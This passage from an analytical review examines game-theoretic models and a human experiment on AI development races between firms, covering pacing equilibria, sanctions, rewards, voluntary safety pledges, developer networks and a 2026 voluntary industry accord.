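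Foresight can change the result more. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their development speeds continuously and can respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms face a shared risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at top speed or pace themselves, which from a tied position means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

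Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make permanent racing worth the same to a firm. They find three cases:

- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

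g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit falls as the rival's capability grows. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

The middle case is closest to Han's dilemma zone, but it doesn't inevitably end in unsafe work. Both firms prefer pacing to racing, except at the lower cutoff, where the two are worth the same. Each is willing to pace if it expects the other to, but a firm can't bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down against a rival that always races. When the hazard is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down even against such a rival, because a disaster would end its own profits too. A safe developer in Han's short race has no such reason for restraint, since it gets no prize against an unsafe rival.

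Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. If new capabilities become visible only when a firm deploys them, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle case, pacing then generally works only if the delay is short enough. As in Han's model, the firms ignore losses to the rest of society. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered those losses.

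### What people did in an experimental race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested the race model with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The round payoffs were those of the model with b = 4, c = 1 and no detection. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

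Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The preregistered test compared 60% with 90% and found no difference. From the second round on, players chose unsafe moves 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice among gambles, didn't predict their moves either.

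The researchers added the 10% group later, and its participants acted unsafely 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after controlling for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

The rules may explain part of the null result. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the 100 units. That move carries a 6.7% risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 60%, and a 10% risk when the maximum is 90%. Both risks are well worth taking for the prize, so the two groups' incentives differed less than the maximums suggest.

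In exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the null results, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had made one in the previous round. In the simplest regression that includes the previous round, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high. In the preregistered form of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

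The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round where both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis included their first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). In the simplest regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, although that result wasn't significant at the 5% level. Because everyone always had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less safe.

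Still, participants' responses to their rivals fit poorly with the model's prediction that conditional play changes nothing in a short race. Han expected in his review that adding more conditional strategies to such a race would also have little or no effect. This seems doubtful for strategies that start unsafe. Many participants opened with an unsafe move and later responded to their rival, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. Against an always-safe rival, this strategy gains half a step in the first round, plays safe afterwards and wins with very little risk.

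In their new model, strong selection favours always-unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60%, and conditionally safe play at 90%. The version that best fits the data has much weaker selection and more random experimentation, so it predicts a mixture of strategies instead of one clear winner. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to the original short race, because the prize came to about 11 units per round in the experiment and 100 in the original example, with a round benefit of 4 in both.

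## Sanctions, rewards, safety pledges and networks in the race

In a short race where unsafe work has a speed advantage of s = 1.5, developers who copy each other end up working unsafely whenever the setback probability is below 0.78, although they would earn more from safe work whenever it is above 0.33. Han and his co-authors looked for ways to reduce unsafe work between these two values. They let developers slow down unsafe rivals, speed up safe ones or sign safety pledges, and they also varied who competes with whom. The examples below keep s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps, and count only the prize unless stated otherwise.

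### Sanctions

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a sanctioner, who always works safely and slows any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. In practice, the sanctioner might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate. Sanctioning takes effort, so the sanctioner slows down too.

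Suppose both lose the same speed x, and x is smaller than s. After the first round the unsafe developer moves at s − x and the sanctioner at 1 − x, so the unsafe developer still wins. But it now needs about W/(s − x) rounds, and its prize per round falls from (1 − p_r)sB/W to about (1 − p_r)(s − x)B/W. The sanctioner gets no prize from this race, and B/2W from a race against another safe developer. It is therefore risk-dominant when

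B/2W > (1 − p_r)(s − x)B/W + (1 − p_r)sB/2W,

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

With x = 1 the threshold is 0.60 instead of 0.78. If x is as large as s, neither developer ever finishes, and the threshold drops to 1 − 1/s, or 0.33, so the range above it covers the whole dilemma zone. The preprint says the condition is easier to meet when the race takes fewer rounds, but its inequality implies the opposite. These sanctions work by making the race longer, which lowers the prize's value per round.

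This makes the result sensitive to how the model values time. In the example, the sanctioned developer needs 198 rounds instead of 67. If 100 rounds take five years, it collects the prize after almost ten. If the model discounted payoffs at 5% a year instead of averaging them per round, the sanction would lower the threshold only from 0.69 to 0.62.

Sanctioners can also remain uncommon even when they are risk-dominant over unsafe developers. When nobody is unsafe, sanctioners earn the same as ordinary safe developers, so the population drifts between the two by chance. Unsafe developers can then replace the ordinary safe ones, and sanctioners are slow to displace them because a lone sanctioner wins nothing. At a setback probability of 0.7, with x = 1, 100 developers and the paper's selection strength of 0.01, the payoffs imply that the population is all-unsafe more than 90% of the time.

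Sanctions are far more powerful when they slow the sanctioner a little and the unsafe rival a lot. Suppose the sanctioner gives up 0.3 of its speed and the rival loses 1. The sanctioner then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the sanctioner wins after about 142 rounds and earns about 70 per round. In a race of 100 steps, the sanctioner wins roughly when the rival's loss of speed exceeds its own by more than s − 1, provided that the sanctioner keeps moving.

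Such sanctions also suppress unsafe work where developers would gain from it. In the innovation zone, at a setback probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each and two safe ones earn 50 each. A sanctioner earns 70 against an unsafe rival, who gets nothing. Sanctioning therefore earns more than unsafe work against either type, so it spreads, and average payoffs fall from 67.5 to 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. If disasters also harmed outsiders, the same sanctions could be beneficial in much of the innovation zone.

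### Rewards

The same paper tests a rewarder, who always works safely and speeds up any rival that did so in the previous round. Sharing knowledge or lending staff might have this effect. Call the speed given to the rival the gain, and the speed that the rewarder gives up the cost. Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at 1 + gain − cost. An unsafe rival receives no help and takes the prize as before. The rewarder is risk-dominant over unsafe developers when

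p_r > 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s).

A reward with a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. If the gain only equals the cost, the threshold doesn't change. Sanctions, however, lower the threshold even when they slow the sanctioner as much as they slow the rival.

Rewarders have a worse problem with other safe developers. An ordinary safe developer accepts a rewarder's help and gives none back, so it moves at a speed of 1 + gain while the rewarder has slowed itself down, and it wins the whole prize. Ordinary safe developers therefore replace rewarders very quickly, and rewarders stay rare.

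Rewarders can still have a large effect by helping to shift development from unsafe to safe. Where the threshold is met, they tend to displace unsafe developers, and ordinary safe developers then displace the rewarders. Unsafe developers eventually return, and the cycle repeats.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with a gain of 3, a cost of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.75. With 100 developers and a selection strength of 0.01, the payoffs imply that the population is unsafe about 96% of the time without incentives and about 20% of the time with rewarders, even though the population consists of rewarders less than 1% of the time. Sanctions with the same two speed changes would leave it unsafe about 30% of the time. But the reward is extremely generous, making an ordinary safe developer four times as fast as normal, while cutting corners makes a developer only 1.5 times as fast. The paper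 found that sanctions did at least as well as rewards in most of the dilemma zone.

Rewards did not cause over-regulation in the paper's simulations. Even if a very generous reward lets rewarders displace unsafe developers in the innovation zone, ordinary safe developers soon replace the rewarders, and unsafe developers then replace the ordinary safe ones. Sanctioners last longer because ordinary safe developers have no advantage over them.

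This fast replacement has a drawback, though. With the generous reward above, a population of rewarders would earn 125 each per round, more than developers earn in any all-safe or all-unsafe population without rewards. Copying cannot sustain such a population, because each developer would earn more by taking help without giving it.

When both sanctioners and rewarders are available, sanctioners also take the rewarders' help without returning it, and the results look much like those with sanctions alone. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high from early on, as it might be for a new aircraft or medical product. That advice follows from the model if over-regulation is a serious loss, but is weaker if most of the harm from a disaster falls on people outside the race.

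### Safety pledges

To sanction unsafe work only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would need to know the setback probability and the speed advantage. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a scheme that doesn't need this information. Before a race, each developer can offer to work safely throughout. The agreement holds only if both sign, and only a developer who signs and then works unsafely can be punished.

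There are five strategies:

- Plain pledgers sign, work safely if the rival also signs, and work unsafely if it doesn't. They never punish anyone.
- Punishing pledgers behave in the same way, but also slow down a rival that breaks an agreement.
- Cheats sign and work unsafely anyway.
- Open refusers don't sign and work unsafely.
- Safe refusers don't sign but always work safely.

In the peer version, punishing a cheat also slows the punisher somewhat, as with the sanctions above. In the institutional version, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations slows down the cheats. The other developer loses nothing by this, so this version has no punishing pledgers, only the other four strategies.

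Open refusers are the people whom unconditional sanctions would hit and this scheme leaves alone. What happens to them depends on how pledgers treat them. When a pledger meets an open refuser, there is no agreement, so both work unsafely and earn the same. The average payoffs per round, leaving out the cost of making a pledge, are:

| Pair of developers | Each earns at p_r = 0.2 | Each earns at p_r = 0.6 |
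|---|---|---|
| Two pledgers | 50 | 50 |
| A pledger and an open refuser | 60 | 30 |
| Two open refusers | 60 | 30 |

A mixed pair gives neither side an advantage, so the only difference is how each type does with its own kind. In the risk-dominance test, a pledger's payoffs add up to B/2W + (1 − p_r)sB/2W, and an open refuser's to twice (1 − p_r)sB/2W. One term cancels from each side, leaving

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

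This threshold is exactly the point at which safe work starts to give developers a higher payoff. Developers who openly refuse to pledge lose to pledgers in the dilemma zone and beat them in the innovation zone, without anyone having to work out which zone the race is in. If pledging reduced a developer's payoff by 1 per round against every rival, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.36.

The threat to work unsafely is essential. If pledgers stayed safe when a rival refused to sign, open refusers could take the whole prize without any risk of punishment, and the threshold would return to 0.78. This requirement is awkward for a safety-minded company, which would have to be willing to work unsafely whenever a competitor refused to sign.

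The cancellation should also work with more than two developers if a single refusal cancels the agreement for everyone. Every developer in a group with a refuser would then be unsafe and earn the same payoff, so the threshold would not rise with the number of competitors as it does without pledges. But pledgers would gain only in groups of only pledgers. In races between five developers, a rare pledger would almost never be in such a group, so pledging would have to become fairly common by chance before it gave much advantage.

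Han and colleagues simulated the two-developer version with the sanction described earlier, which slows the punisher by 0.3 and the rival by 1. Without pledges, the sanction suppressed unsafe work in a large part of the innovation zone. When developers could make pledges, unsafe work remained common in that zone and safe work spread in the dilemma zone. When the sanction slowed both developers equally, pledges still reduced unsafe work in the lower part of the dilemma zone, but some cheats survived.

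Cheats are harder to deal with than open refusers, because a pledger works safely against them. A punishing pledger faces a cheat on the same terms as a sanctioner faces an unsafe developer. If punishment slows both by 1, the pledger is risk-dominant only above 0.60. Between 0.33 and 0.60, pledgers would therefore beat open refusers but lose to cheats.

A penalty from an outside body also has to be large enough. If it takes only 0.5 off a cheat's speed, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 1, matching its rival's speed, but keeps its half-step lead from the first round and wins. With a penalty of 1, the cheat falls behind and loses. If breaches go unseen or unpunished, cheats compete against safe rivals just as unsafe developers do in the original race, so the threshold is again 0.78.

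The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, is also voluntary but lacks this kind of enforcement. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds no penalties and notes that the accord calls for controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development.

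Han's claim that pledges produce the best outcome in every zone also holds only if developers' payoffs are a good measure of welfare. If disasters harmed outsiders too, unsafe work could still spread where safe work would be better for society as a whole.

The idea that nobody needs to know the risk has a related difficulty. Developers' earnings in the model already include the average losses from disasters, so information about risk reaches them through other developers' results. This seems reasonable for frequent, moderate failures. But if a disaster were rare, or would end the race for everyone, developers would have no record of losses to learn from, and unsafe developers would look successful until it happened.

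### Networks of developers

All these calculations assume that any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network. Each developer races against its neighbours and may copy one whose total payoff from its races is higher. The model includes only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies, with no sanctions or pledges.

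On a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, the results were almost the same as when every developer interacted with every other, and using eight neighbours made little difference. Inequality in the number of links did matter. The team generated scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which most developers have few links and a handful, known as hubs, have very many. The average was four links each, as on the grid. In short races, safe work persisted over a much wider range of setback probabilities on these networks than on the grid, especially when a developer's neighbours were often linked to each other. Unsafe work remained a problem at the lower end of the dilemma zone.

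A hub's large total payoff probably explains much of this. For example, if the setback probability is 0.5, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 75 from each race, or 3,000 in total. A neighbour with four links can earn at most 300, so neighbours tend to copy the hub. Once they have all become unsafe, the hub earns only 37.5 from each race, or 1,500 in total, whereas a safe hub with 40 links whose neighbours have copied it earns 2,000. Because hubs end up surrounded by developers who act as they do, the network favours hubs whose strategy works well when others use it too.

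The researchers then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In the dilemma zone, at a setback probability of 0.5, unsafe work fell sharply as they made the hubs safe, then levelled off as they reached developers with fewer links. Starting with the less connected members of the same top 10% didn't produce as sharp a fall. In the innovation zone, at a setback probability of 0.1, unsafe work declined more gradually, so a policy aimed at a few hubs would cause less over-regulation there. Giving the permanently safe developers extra speed or money added very little.

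Long races were much more sensitive. Hubs in these races favoured unsafe work, sometimes even where developers would have earned more from safe work. But making the best-connected of 1,000 developers always work safely was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs. This also happened where developers would have earned more from unsafe work, so in the model's terms a very small intervention could cause a great deal of over-regulation.

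These results depend heavily on developers comparing total payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, scale-free networks behaved almost like the grid, and the benefit in the dilemma zone nearly vanished. A hub no longer looks more successful just because it takes part in more races. In the example above, a safe hub among safe neighbours scores 50 per link, while an unsafe developer whose rivals are all safe scores 75.

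Smaller firms may notice a large company's total profit when it is active in many markets. Return on investment is closer to the version that divides payoffs by the number of links. It's also unclear whether the number of links varies enough among frontier AI developers, since the few leading ones mostly compete directly with one another. That is closer to the setting where everyone interacts with everyone, in which fixing 10% of developers as safe had very little effect on the rest.
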